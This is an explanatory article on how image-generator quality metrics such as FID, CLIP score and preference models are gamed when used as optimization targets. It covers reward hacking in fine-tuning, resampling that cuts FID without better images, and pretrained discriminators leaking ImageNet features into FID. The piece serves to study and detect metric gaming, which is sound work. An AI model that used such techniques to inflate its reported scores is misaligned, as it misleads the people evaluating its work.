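# Gaming image quality metrics when they become optimization targets

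## What are the metrics, and how do they become targets?

Image quality metrics are automatic scores for the output of image generators, which are programs that produce pictures from random noise or a written prompt. Researchers use them to compare generators without paying people to look at thousands of samples. Developers also use them to improve generators, by training on the scores, steering sampling with them, and using them to choose images or whole models. When a metric is used this way, the generator can drift toward images that the metric scores too highly, so the score improves while the pictures stay the same or get worse. This can happen without anyone intending it, because an optimization procedure favors whatever scores well, regardless of why.

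Most of the experiments involve one of two kinds of image model. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images, and the discriminator learns to tell those images from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. After training, the generator makes an image in a single pass. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise that developers have added to real images. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over several dozen steps, with the prompt as an extra input.

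The metrics usually pass an image through a feature network, a neural network trained earlier for another task, such as naming the objects in photographs. They rarely compare pixels directly, because shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel changes almost every pixel value, though no viewer would notice. The values in one of the network's inner layers form a list of several hundred or a few thousand numbers, called the image's features or embedding. The score can't reflect anything about the image that the network discards before that layer.

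### Four families of score

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash Equilibrium*, introduced the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, to measure how closely a GAN's output resembles real images. The feature network is Inception-v3, a classifier for the 1,000 object categories of the ImageNet photo collection, and it turns each image into 2,048 numbers. FID treats the features of the real images as one multidimensional bell curve (a Gaussian), those of the generated images as another, and measures the distance between the two:

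$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|_2^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the average feature vectors of the real and generated images. The first term is the squared distance between them, which is large when the generated images contain, on average, too much or too little of some feature. $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ are covariance matrices, which record how much each feature varies across a set and which features vary together. The trace, Tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal. With a single feature, the second term reduces to $(\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$, the squared difference between the two standard deviations, so it penalizes a generator whose output varies too little or too much. A lower score is better, and a score of zero means the two sets have the same averages and covariances.

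Two distributions are identical only if all their statistical moments match, but FID compares only the first two, the means and covariances of 2,048 image features. Heusel and colleagues chose these for practical reasons. They tested FID by adding noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls to photographs of faces, and by mixing in unrelated pictures. FID rose steadily with the amount of damage, but the test covered only the kinds of damage the researchers thought of. Two sets of images can differ visibly and still have a low FID if the features don't capture the difference, or if the difference doesn't show up in their means and covariances.

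FID also describes a set of pictures, never a single one. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) points out that reliably estimating a 2,048-by-2,048 covariance matrix takes far more than 2,048 samples, and that the usual number is around 50,000. The formula doesn't use the prompt. It also works with feature networks other than Inception-v3, giving a Fréchet distance (FD) in the chosen network's features, and some newer measures, such as FDr6, average over several networks.

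The CLIP score does use the prompt. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI trained on 400 million images with their captions from the web. Training pulled the embeddings of matching pairs together and pushed those of mismatched pairs apart. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned this into a metric:

$$\text{CLIP score}(c, v) = 2.5 \cdot \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0)$$

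The vectors $c$ and $v$ are the embeddings of the text and the image, and $\cos(c,v)$ is the cosine of the angle between them. Hessel and colleagues saw cosines between roughly 0 and 0.4, and the factor 2.5 stretches that range to about 0 to 1. They built the score to grade machine-written captions for a given photograph. People who evaluate image generators instead fix the text and let the image vary, which gives an optimizer far more room than varying a one-line caption would. The score can be computed for a single image, without real images for comparison. It measures only how close the two vectors are, so it does not test whether the image looks realistic.

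An aesthetic predictor is simpler still. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes the widely used LAION version, a linear model that takes CLIP's embedding of an image and predicts how much people would say they like the image on a scale from 1 to 10. It was trained on ratings of AI-generated pictures, logos, and photographs from an online photo contest. Schuhmann's team also trained larger networks, some with slightly lower prediction error, but kept the linear model because its top-ranked images looked best to them. The model doesn't take the prompt as input, so a good portrait of a dog gets the same score whether the user asked for a dog or a bridge.

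Preference models try to cover all of this at once by learning from people's choices between images for the same prompt. In the app behind *Pick-a-Pic* (2023), which supplied the training data for a model named PickScore, a user writes a caption, receives two images and picks one, and a new image then replaces the rejected one. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, hired trained annotators instead and collected about 137,000 comparisons. Their network outputs a number $f(T, x)$ for prompt $T$ and image $x$, and training minimizes

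$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(f(T, x_i) - f(T, x_j)\big)\right]$$

where $x_i$ is the image that people preferred, $x_j$ the one they rejected, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Underneath is the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which takes $\sigma$ of the difference in scores as the probability that a person prefers the first image. A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73 percent chance of winning, a lead of 2 points to 88 percent. Only differences count, so the absolute level of a preference score has no meaning of its own.

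Even before anyone optimizes them, these scores track human preferences only modestly. On 6,399 held-back comparisons, Xu and colleagues found that ImageReward picked the human favorite 65.1 percent of the time, the aesthetic predictor 57.4 percent and CLIP 54.8 percent. Chance would give 50 percent. The annotators agreed with one another only 65.3 percent of the time, which left little room for a higher score. For six generators that the researchers ranked by eye, ImageReward reproduced the order exactly. CLIP's order had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking, and FID's had 0.09, which is close to none. However, six models make a small sample, and the FID values came from a standard set of captions while the human ranking used prompts from real users.

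### From score to target

The most direct way to turn a score into a target is to make it the training loss. Every term of the FID formula is differentiable, so in principle a generator can be trained by gradient descent to minimize FID. But computing FID requires tens of thousands of images, and a training step uses perhaps a thousand. To get around this, Yang and colleagues kept running statistics over many past batches and sent gradients through only the current batch.

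More often, the score serves as a reward for fine-tuning a generator that can already make images. In direct reward backpropagation, the reward model's gradient passes through the image into the generator's weights, so each update uses information about how changing the pixels would change the score. Xu and colleagues' method works this way. They noticed that in a 40-step diffusion process, ImageReward scores are uniformly low up to about step 15 and distinguish good images from bad only after about step 30, so they apply the reward at a random step between 30 and 40. Policy-gradient fine-tuning uses only the reward's value, so the reward can be anything that returns a number, including an object detector or a program that reads text in images. The generator makes several images, the reward model scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. In GRPO, a popular variant,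 each score counts relative to those of other images for the same prompt.

A score can also guide sampling without changing the generator's weights. At each denoising step, the software computes how to change the half-finished image to raise the score, and nudges it in that direction. Classifier guidance is the original example. It requires a classifier trained on noisy intermediate images, whereas preference models, as Xu and colleagues note, are trained on finished ones.

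Selection is the least conspicuous way a metric becomes a target, and probably the most common. Someone generates many candidates and keeps the ones that score best, without computing a gradient. Xu and colleagues used ImageReward to choose one image out of 64. Heusel and colleagues used FID to set learning rates and decide when to stop training, in the same paper that introduced the metric. Developers also use scores to select training data. Stable Diffusion V1 was trained on images that the LAION predictor had rated 5 or higher, a pool that Schuhmann puts at 600 million.

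A metric can also become a target by accident. Some GANs use a discriminator built on a network pretrained to classify ImageNet. Inception-v3, the network FID uses to extract features, was trained on the same task, so the generator trains against something that resembles the metric even though FID isn't in its loss. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi et al., 2022) reports one such GAN that matched another model on FID but did worse in human evaluation.

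### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

The general problem is older than image generators. In a 1975 remark about monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart said that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the idea through a reformulation by Keith Hoskin to Marilyn Strathern, who popularized it. The familiar wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

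Machine learning researchers call the result reward hacking: the optimizer raises a reward by exploiting its errors, while the quality that the reward stands for stalls or falls. Making this exact is harder than it looks. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, observe that if you optimize the exact opposite of what you want, quality certainly falls, yet nobody would call that hacking, because the score was never a reasonable stand-in. They therefore require that score and true goal correlate over the behavior of some base policy, which for images means the generator before optimization. Hacking has occurred if optimizing the score leaves true quality below where the base policy had it. *GARDO* (2025) applies a condition of this form to image generators:

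$$J(\pi, R) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}}, R) \quad \text{for some } \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \tilde{R})$$

Here $R$ is the true reward, $\tilde{R}$ is the proxy, and $J$ is the average reward a generator receives. The generator $\pi$ maximizes the proxy, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original generator. In the paper's example, the reward is for legible text in the image, and fine-tuning raises it but makes the picture around the text worse.

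This definition leaves out the case in which quality merely stops improving. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call Goodhart's law weak when further optimization is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. Researchers can't measure either effect directly for images because nobody has a formula for $R$, so in practice they ask people to judge quality. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) accordingly describes reward hacking as rising scores on images that humans judge to be worse.

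A score that ranks ordinary images tolerably well can fail as a target partly because of selection. Suppose that a score equals true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow bell curves of the same width. Among images that score well above average, half of the excess is then quality and half is error, on average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the standard name for this effect, regressional Goodhart. It is fairly benign, because picking images with higher scores still improves quality, though by less than the scores increase. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal. If the tail is long, so that very large errors are less rare, optimizing the measure can work against the goal.

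Optimizing an image generator against a metric can also push its images outside the range where the metric correlated with quality, a problem called extremal Goodhart. A preference model is trained on comparisons of images from existing generators. Its training loss constrains the scores of those images and similar ones, but constrains very little about the scores of images unlike any in the training comparisons. Some of these unfamiliar images will get absurdly high scores. An evaluator who only uses the model to score images will almost never encounter one, but an optimizer with enough steps will move directly toward them.

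There is also a causal version, in which the score depends on a feature that accompanies quality but does not cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from text. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to favor length, and selecting for a high score then yields longer answers that are no better. Vivid color could play the same role in images.

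### Held-out metrics

The easiest way to detect this kind of gaming is to check a held-out metric, one that had no role in training, guidance or selection. If the images are really better, several reasonable metrics should improve. An exploited error is usually particular to one network, so only the score being optimized improves.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the generator Janus-Pro on one reward at a time. With an object detector as the reward, the detector's score rose while the preference and aesthetic scores fell. With the preference model HPS as the reward, HPS and the aesthetic score rose while measures of whether the image matched the prompt fell. PickScore, which was never used as a reward, showed no consistent upward trend in any run. The researchers also looked at the images and found bent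 tennis rackets and duplicated limbs under every reward they tried. These defects make hacking a better explanation for the falling scores than a real trade-off, such as plainer scenes in exchange for the right objects.

The choice of held-out metric matters because a metric shares many of the target's errors when both use features from similarly trained networks. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues selected generated images so that their predicted ImageNet classes occurred as often as in the real data. Across five datasets, this lowered FID, which uses features from an ImageNet classifier, by 8 to 11 percent. FD in the features of ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier, fell by 3 to 11 percent, which might have been mistaken for confirmation. In the features of CLIP, which was not trained on ImageNet, FD fell by about 2 percent at most.

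Even unrelated metrics can miss the same defects. Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of images, each with one image that had visible structural defects and one that did not. HPS scored the clean image higher in 53 percent of the pairs, and the aesthetic predictor did so in 42 percent. The set was small and curated for this purpose, but if neither score reliably distinguishes sound images from deformed ones, training on one and evaluating with the other will not reveal the deformities.

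## Can FID fall without better images?

FID can fall a long way without any change to the images themselves. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues showed this by selecting among images that a generator had already made. They attribute the effect to the features FID uses, which correspond so closely to ImageNet categories that the FID between two sets of images can fall just because the same incidental objects appear equally often in both.

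### One layer away from class scores

The last stage of Inception-v3 is simple. Its final convolutional layer produces 2,048 maps, each an 8-by-8 grid that records how strongly one learned pattern responds in each part of the image. The network averages each map over the grid, which leaves the 2,048 numbers that FID uses. To classify the image, the network needs only one more layer:

$$z = Wf + b, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

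Here $f$ is the feature vector, $W$ and $b$ are constants learned in training, $z$ holds the raw class scores (the logits), and $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. The map $Wf + b$ is affine, meaning it only takes weighted sums of the features and adds constants. So whatever distinguishes a seat belt from a bow tie must already be present in $f$, in a form that a weighted sum can pick out.

If the features have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, this layer produces logits with mean $W\mu + b$ and covariance $W\Sigma W^\top$. If two sets of images have an FID of zero, their logits therefore have the same mean and covariance. Matching logit means and covariances doesn't guarantee an FID of zero, because the layer reduces 2,048 features to 1,008 logits (Lee and Kim, 2026, *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*) and must lose some information. The loss seems to matter little in practice. Kynkäänniemi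 and colleagues computed the distance on both features and logits for many training snapshots of one GAN, and the two sets of values correlated almost perfectly.

They had other reasons to doubt these features. A network trained to classify can ignore anything that doesn't help it classify, and ImageNet classifiers rely more on texture than on shape. Averaging over the grid also discards where in the image a pattern occurred. Feature spaces that track human judgments of similarity keep the positions, but they have around 6 million dimensions, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate the statistics of a distribution with that many dimensions from a finite number of images.

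### Where FID is sensitive

Many of the experiments used StyleGAN2, a GAN, trained on FFHQ, a collection of face photographs. ImageNet has no category for a face or a person, but the class probabilities must still add up to 1, so the classifier's top class for a portrait is usually an accessory, such as a bow tie, a seat belt or a mortarboard. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues call these poorly fitting matches fringe features.

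To see which parts of a picture affect FID, they adapted Grad-CAM, a technique for finding the image regions behind a classifier's decision. Because FID needs a whole set of images, they computed the mean and covariance of 49,999 generated ones, added one more, and calculated how FID would respond to small changes in that image's feature maps. If $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of map $k$ at grid position $(i, j)$, the importance of the map is the average squared gradient over the 64 positions:

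$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial\, \mathrm{FID}}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right|^2$$

The heatmap is the sum of all the maps, each multiplied by its $\alpha_k$, enlarged to the size of the picture.

For generated faces, the areas most important to FID were typically outside the face. They coincided with the object that the classifier ranked first, even though the calculation didn't use the classifier's predictions. Heatmaps averaged over 50,000 images also showed that FID was more sensitive to the surroundings than to the face. For generated cats, the heatmaps were centered much more on the animal, because ImageNet has several categories of cat, but they also highlighted background objects such as washbasins. As a check, the researchers added noise to either the more important or the less important half of each image's pixels. Noise in the more important half raised FID more.

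In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023) repeated the analysis with other feature networks. They reached the same conclusion about Inception-v3 and faces, and saw similar behavior in a newer classifier trained on a larger version of ImageNet with more categories. The heatmaps for CLIP centered on lips and eyes, while those for DINOv2, a network trained on images without labels, covered the overall structure of the picture as well as the main objects.

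These heatmaps show where a small change moves FID most, but FID also responds to changes in faces. It rose in Heusel and colleagues' tests with damaged face photographs, so a generator that makes badly deformed faces will still score poorly. The fringe features matter more when two generators both make decent faces, because a difference in the number of bow ties can outweigh a modest difference in the faces.

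### Two worked examples

Suppose that FID used a single feature, equal to 1 if a shirt collar is visible and 0 if not. A collar appears in 70 percent of the real images and 50 percent of the generated ones. A yes-or-no feature that equals 1 with probability $p$ has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$, so the distance is

$$(0.7 - 0.5)^2 + \left(\sqrt{0.21} - \sqrt{0.25}\right)^2 \approx 0.0400 + 0.0017 \approx 0.042$$

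Suppose a generator produces 1,000 images, 500 with a collar and 500 without. Keeping all of the first group and a random 214 of the second leaves collars in 500 of 714 images, or 70 percent. The means and variances now match those of the real images, and the distance drops to 0. The remaining images are unchanged, and they were chosen without regard to whether the faces were well formed. Counting each image with a collar 1.4 times and each image without one 0.6 times gives the same result without discarding any.

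Two different distributions can also have a distance of zero. Suppose a feature of the real images follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, while the same feature of each generated image is $-1$ or $+1$ with equal probability. The generated values also have mean 0 and variance 1, so the distance is $(0-0)^2 + (1-1)^2 = 0$. Yet about 38 percent of the real images lie within half a standard deviation of the mean, and none of the generated ones do. If the feature tracked brightness, the generated set would contain dark and bright images but none of average brightness.

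*What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) proves that for any distribution with a finite, nonzero covariance, in any number of dimensions, there is a different distribution with the same mean and covariance, so the FID between them is zero. Chen also built an example in Inception-v3's feature space, a set of 2,500 feature vectors in two clusters, adjusted to have exactly the mean and covariance of 2,500 real images. Its FID was 0.003. A second set of 2,500 real images scored far worse, at 19.5.

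That gap exaggerates the problem, because 2,500 images are too few to estimate the covariance well, and the sampling error raises the FID of real images. Chen also drew samples from a two-cluster distribution that matched the real features only in the long run, which gave them the same sampling error. With 25,000 samples, the fakes scored 2.00 and real images 1.99, so the fakes no longer scored better, but FID didn't distinguish them from real images. The fakes were feature vectors, which may not all correspond to actual images.

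### Resampling finished images

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues selected generated images so that their ImageNet categories matched those of the real images. They discarded any generated image whose top-ranked category (its Top-1 class) already had as many images as in the real set. For faces, this lowered FID by 11 percent, from 5.30 to 4.70. A viewer might not be able to tell whether the images had improved by that much, so the researchers looked for a stronger effect.

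They generated 250,000 candidate images and gave each one a weight $w_i$. Then they used gradient descent to find the weights that minimized FID, with a weighted average in place of the generated images' ordinary average:

$$\mu_g(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weighted covariance $\Sigma_g(w)$ has the corresponding form. The optimization changed only the weights and took about 100,000 steps and 48 hours on one GPU. The researchers then drew 50,000 images from the candidates with replacement, using the weights as probabilities.

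| Generated images | FID before | FID after | Change in FID | Change in FD, ResNet-50 | Change in FD, SwAV | Change in FD, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (FFHQ) | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66.4% | −37.0% | −12.7% | −4.3% |
| Places (LSUN) | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72.3% | −38.5% | −16.7% | −11.1% |
| Dogs (AFHQ-v2) | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42.2% | −17.1% | −5.8% | −4.9% |

The last three columns show how the Fréchet distance changed on features that the optimization didn't use. The improvement was roughly half as large on features from ResNet-50, which shares Inception-v3's ImageNet training. It was much smaller on features from CLIP and from SwAV, which learns without class labels. The dog experiment was smaller, with 25,000 candidates and 4,678 real images.

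Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared random samples from before and after the optimization and saw no clear improvement, even though FID had fallen by 60 percent. If a new generator achieved that reduction, researchers would call it a breakthrough and expect anyone to see the difference. To check whether the optimization had simply removed the failures, they looked at images with weights in the top and bottom tenth. Both groups contained realistic images and images with obvious defects, in roughly equal proportions. The researchers inspected the images themselves, without a panel of outside raters.

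They named the phenomenon the perceptual null space of FID. In linear algebra, the null space of a map is the set of inputs that it sends to zero. Here the map is human perception, and the null space is the set of changes to a group of images that alter FID but make no visible difference to quality. The resampling results indicate that this null space is large.

The researchers also tested how much of the effect comes from the classifier's top few choices. They represented each image as a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each of its $N$ most probable categories. They then chose weights so that real and generated images matched in how often each category appeared in these lists and which categories appeared together. FID fell quickly even for small $N$ and leveled off slightly above the result of the full optimization, while FD on CLIP features barely moved. FID fell much less when they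 used $N$ categories from the middle of the ranking. When they optimized the weights on the logits instead of the features, FID for faces still dropped to 2.22. Matching the class scores alone was therefore enough to achieve most of the available reduction.

The weights probably made the two sets more alike in Inception-v3's features generally, rather than exploiting the gap in the coin-flip example by matching only the mean and covariance. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also measured the Kernel Inception Distance, or KID, which uses the same features as FID but compares images in pairs instead of fitting a Gaussian to each set. Its standard version compares the first three moments, and a variant with a different kernel compares all of them. Both fell by about 88 percent on faces, although the optimization had targeted only FID. A better formula on the same features would therefore not have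 shown that FID had been gamed.

FID depends on the software and the number of images used to compute it, as well as on the generator. The same face generator scores 5.30 with the TensorFlow copy of Inception-v3 and 3.69 with the PyTorch copy, a drop of 30 percent. With 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images instead of 50,000 of each, it scores 11.65. A paper that copies a competitor's published FID and computes its own with different software can report a large improvement that doesn't exist.

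### How far the result goes

The resampling arguably did improve the results. FID is supposed to measure how well a generator reproduces a whole collection, and a generator that makes too few collars reproduces it less well. Scores on the alternative features also improved slightly, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues accept that the results may have become better in some minor way. But they point to the size of the mismatch. A 66 percent fall in FID suggests a very different generator, while a 4 percent fall on CLIP features suggests nearly the same one. They also found that CLIP features can respond to larger improvements. In another comparison in the same paper, the CLIP distance fell by about 40 percent and the images were visibly better.

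The experiment's comparison features are a weaker point. Stein and colleagues had more than 1,000 paid participants judge whether images were real or generated, and collected 207,000 responses covering 41 generators. They then checked which features gave distances that agreed with these judgments. SwAV and CLIP-B/32, the small version of CLIP that Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had used, did relatively poorly. DINOv2 and a larger CLIP model did much better. A nearly unchanged distance on the weaker features is therefore limited evidence that quality didn't change. The experiment didn't alter any picture, though, so realism could have improved only if the weights favored the better pictures, and comparing pictures with high and low weights gave no sign of that.

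Stein and colleagues' study suggests that the problem also affects comparisons where nobody has tried to manipulate the score. They found no strong correlation between FID and how often people mistook generated images for real ones, except on CIFAR10, a dataset of tiny pictures. Diffusion models usually fooled people most often, yet GANs often had the lower FID. The researchers found that differences in the diversity of the images didn't explain this result.

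Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still see uses for FID. They consider a high value a reliable sign that training has failed, and they find FID dependable for following a single training run. They also report that when FID improves after a small change, such as a different hyperparameter, the images generally seem to improve too. They base this last claim on conversations with people who had trained over 10,000 generative models, not on an experiment. They warn that FID can mislead in comparisons between different architectures or training methods, because one generator may happen to reproduce the fringe features better. Their main example is a GAN whose discriminator starts from an ImageNet classifier.

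Lee and Kim describe a case in which even a small change in FID is misleading. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.5, a text-to-image diffusion model, and compared them with COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. Using more denoising steps reduced the numerical error in each image and raised its ImageReward score, but FID got worse. To find out why, they split FID into a sum of contributions from 2,048 perpendicular directions in feature space. At 50 steps, FID was 14.6, and 24 percent of it came from one direction, which runs from cluttered scenes to pictures of a single subject. As the number of steps increased from 15 to 50, the generated images drifted toward single subjects, and this direction accounted for about two-thirds of the increase in FID.

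Someone who chose the number of steps by FID would thus have picked the images with lower ImageReward scores. ImageReward is only a proxy for quality, but the lower numerical error supports the same conclusion. FID was right about the collection as a whole, since the generated pictures were simpler than COCO's. Changing the feature network wouldn't remove this bias, because the direction that contributed most with DINOv2 features was also related to simplicity of composition.

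Other researchers have followed Kynkäänniemi and colleagues' advice to check FID gains on features from a network that wasn't trained to classify ImageNet. *Improving Statistical Fidelity for Neural Image Compression with Implicit Local Likelihood Models* (2023) describes a compression method trained using VGG, another ImageNet classifier, so its lower FID could have come from better-matched categories. The advantage remained when the distance was recomputed with SwAV features. *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025) concludes that its gains are not due to information leaking from ImageNet, but its results are more mixed. Its generator beat a competitor, SiD, on both FID and the CLIP-based distance for animal faces and ImageNet. On human faces, its FID was 0.83 against SiD's 1.55, but its CLIP-based distance was 0.81 against SiD's 0.80.

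## Do pretrained discriminators lower FID more than they improve images?

The resampling experiment was designed to lower FID. Training a GAN can have a similar effect unintentionally if the discriminator contains a network trained on ImageNet, because the generator then learns to match features much like the ones FID measures. For photographs of faces, there is good evidence that FID makes such a generator look better than it is. For several other kinds of image, people preferred the results too, so part of the improvement was real.

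### A frozen network inside the discriminator

A discriminator extracts features from an image and uses them to decide whether the image is real. An ordinary discriminator learns to do both from scratch while the generator keeps changing, which makes training slow and unstable. In *Projected GANs Converge Faster*, Sauer, Chitta and colleagues (2021) took the features from EfficientNet-Lite1, a small classifier already trained on ImageNet. They froze its weights and trained only small discriminators on top of it.

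Plugging in a pretrained network didn't work well. Its features make real and generated images so easy to tell apart that the generator gets almost no useful gradient. Sauer and colleagues therefore attached a separate discriminator to each of four layers of the network, from a detailed 64-by-64 grid of features down to an abstract 8-by-8 one. They also mixed the features using random, untrained convolutions, so that a discriminator couldn't rely on only a few prominent ones. On photographs of churches, FID was 15 percent worse than with an ordinary discriminator when the features weren't mixed, and 76 percent better when they were.

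The training objective is the usual GAN objective, summed over the layers:

$$\min_{G} \max_{\{D_l\}} \sum_{l} \Big( \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D_l(P_l(x))] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D_l(P_l(G(z))))] \Big)$$

Here $x$ is a real image, $G(z)$ is the image that the generator makes from random numbers $z$, and $P_l$ is the fixed step that turns an image into mixed features at layer $l$. The discriminator $D_l$ sees only those features. Sauer and colleagues prove that if every discriminator is as good as it can be, the generator minimizes a constant plus

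$$2\sum_{l} \mathrm{JSD}\big(\text{real features at layer } l \,\|\, \text{generated features at layer } l\big)$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) measures the difference between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical. The generator is therefore optimal exactly when its images have the same distribution of features as real images at every layer. A defect that leaves the features unchanged does not increase the generator's loss. In principle there should be few such defects, since the shallow layers retain most of the information in an image, but real discriminators fall short of the ideal ones in the proof.

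On churches, the method matched StyleGAN2's best FID after training on 1.1 million images instead of 88 million, which took less than 3 hours instead of 5 days. Sauer and colleagues measured this speedup by FID, so if FID overstates the quality of the method's images, it also overstates the speedup. But their sample images show recognizable buildings early in training, so the speedup isn't just an artifact of the metric.

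*Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training* (2021) describes a related approach, vision-aided GANs. The researchers start with an ordinary GAN and fit a linear classifier to the features of each of several pretrained networks to find which network best separates real images from generated ones. They add a discriminator based on that network, then repeat the process, using up to three networks. They keep the original discriminator because training diverged when they used only pretrained ones. They add each new discriminator to the training snapshot with the lowest FID so far, and they also choose the final snapshot by FID. FID therefore influences the result through selection as well as through any overlap between its features and those the discriminators use.

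StyleGAN-XL, a 2022 model by Sauer and two coauthors, scaled the projected approach to larger and more varied datasets. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues list it with the other two as methods whose FID should be interpreted with particular care.

### How the features leak into FID

Suppose a face generator puts seat belts in too few of its portraits. A discriminator built on an ImageNet classifier can use the shortage to recognize generated images, and the generator learns to draw more seat belts. FID then falls even if the faces haven't improved, because its features reflect the same shortage. An ordinary discriminator could also learn to detect seat belts, but a pretrained one responds to them from the first training step.

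Sauer and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and avoided using an Inception network in the discriminator so that it wouldn't correlate too strongly with FID. They also computed FD on features from SwAV, CLIP and VirTex, the last of which was trained on photo captions. These distances ranked the generators in the same order as FID, and they concluded from the SwAV results that overlapping features didn't explain their low FIDs.

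Choosing a different ImageNet classifier provides limited protection, though, because EfficientNet could overlap with Inception-v3 just as ResNet-50 did in the resampling experiment.

Other results suggest that the leak isn't the whole explanation. Sauer and colleagues trained one projected GAN with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and another with a ResNet-50 trained by CLIP's method on captioned web images. On churches, the CLIP version had the lower FID, 3.80 against 4.40, so a low FID doesn't require ImageNet features. Networks that classified ImageNet more accurately didn't produce lower FIDs. One of the most accurate, a large vision transformer, produced the worst FID of the ten networks compared, 12.38.

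The frozen network seemed to affect which parts of a picture the generator got right. Some animal pictures showed what Sauer and colleagues call "floating heads", convincing animals that looked like cutouts on a blurry or bland background. They suggest this happens because image classifiers are nearly as accurate with the background removed. A discriminator built on a classifier may therefore barely penalize a bad background once the animal looks right.

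### Faces at equal FID

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tested for the leak on the FFHQ face dataset. They trained a Projected FastGAN, which combines Sauer and colleagues' discriminator with the generator from FastGAN, a GAN designed to train quickly. They compared it with a StyleGAN2 that had roughly the same FID and similar recall. Recall measures variety as the share of real images that fall within the region of feature space covered by the generated ones. Similar recall makes it less likely that one generator compensated for worse faces with more variety.

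Projected FastGAN and StyleGAN2 had about the same FID, but random samples from Projected FastGAN had many more distorted faces. StyleGAN2's Fréchet distance on CLIP features was also about 40 percent lower. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues conclude that at least some of Projected FastGAN's apparent improvement lies in FID's perceptual null space, meaning that it lowers FID without making the images look better.

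The comparison is good evidence that FID overstated the quality of Projected FastGAN's images, but it doesn't isolate the cause. The two models also have different generators, and Sauer and colleagues report that FastGAN's generator makes unrealistic images for some of its random inputs. The generator could therefore have caused the distortions, and the leak could explain why FID didn't penalize them enough. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues say they believe the leak happened. A cleaner test would use the same generator throughout and vary only what the discriminator's frozen network had been trained on.

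### What people preferred

Sauer and colleagues had already run a human study with 28 people unfamiliar with their method. Participants saw real images from a dataset, then two sheets of nine random samples each, and ranked the sheets by fidelity (how closely the samples resembled the real images) and by diversity. The study covered ten datasets, with three pairs of sheets for each. The sheets came from Projected GAN (with the FastGAN generator), the original FastGAN, StyleGAN2-ADA (a version of StyleGAN2 that augments its training images) and the real data.

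For faces, StyleGAN2-ADA won 32 percent of the fidelity comparisons, Projected GAN won 5 percent, FastGAN won 2 percent, and real photographs won the rest. StyleGAN2-ADA also won more of the diversity comparisons than Projected GAN, 24 percent to 12 percent. The FID ranking was the opposite, with 3.08 for Projected GAN and 7.32 for StyleGAN2-ADA.

The other datasets were more favorable to Projected GAN. This table shows the changes from StyleGAN2-ADA to Projected GAN, calculated from the published scores. The last two columns show each generator's share of fidelity wins. The datasets where FD on CLIP features fell least in proportion to FID come first.

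| Dataset | Change in FID | Change in FD, CLIP | Wins, StyleGAN2-ADA | Wins, Projected GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churches | −73% | −14% | 16% | 9% |
| Faces (FFHQ) | −58% | −27% | 32% | 5% |
| Landscapes | −57% | −45% | 21% | 17% |
| Bedrooms | −87% | −72% | 5% | 16% |
| Pokémon | −35% | −29% | 10% | 38% |
| Street scenes | −59% | −50% | 17% | 15% |
| Dog faces | −71% | −63% | 4% | 55% |
| Rendered shapes | −91% | −83% | 14% | 42% |
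| Flowers | −36% | −40% | 17% | 25% |
| Paintings | −35% | −48% | 16% | 28% |

Projected GAN had a lower FID than StyleGAN2-ADA on all ten datasets, while people preferred its fidelity on six. People preferred StyleGAN2-ADA on the three datasets at the top and, by only 2 percentage points, on street scenes. This pattern suggests that a fall in FID deserves suspicion when FD on CLIP features falls much less. The evidence is weak because only 28 people judged three pairs per dataset, so each vote counts for about 1 percentage point. Of the four preferences for StyleGAN2-ADA, only the one for faces is large.

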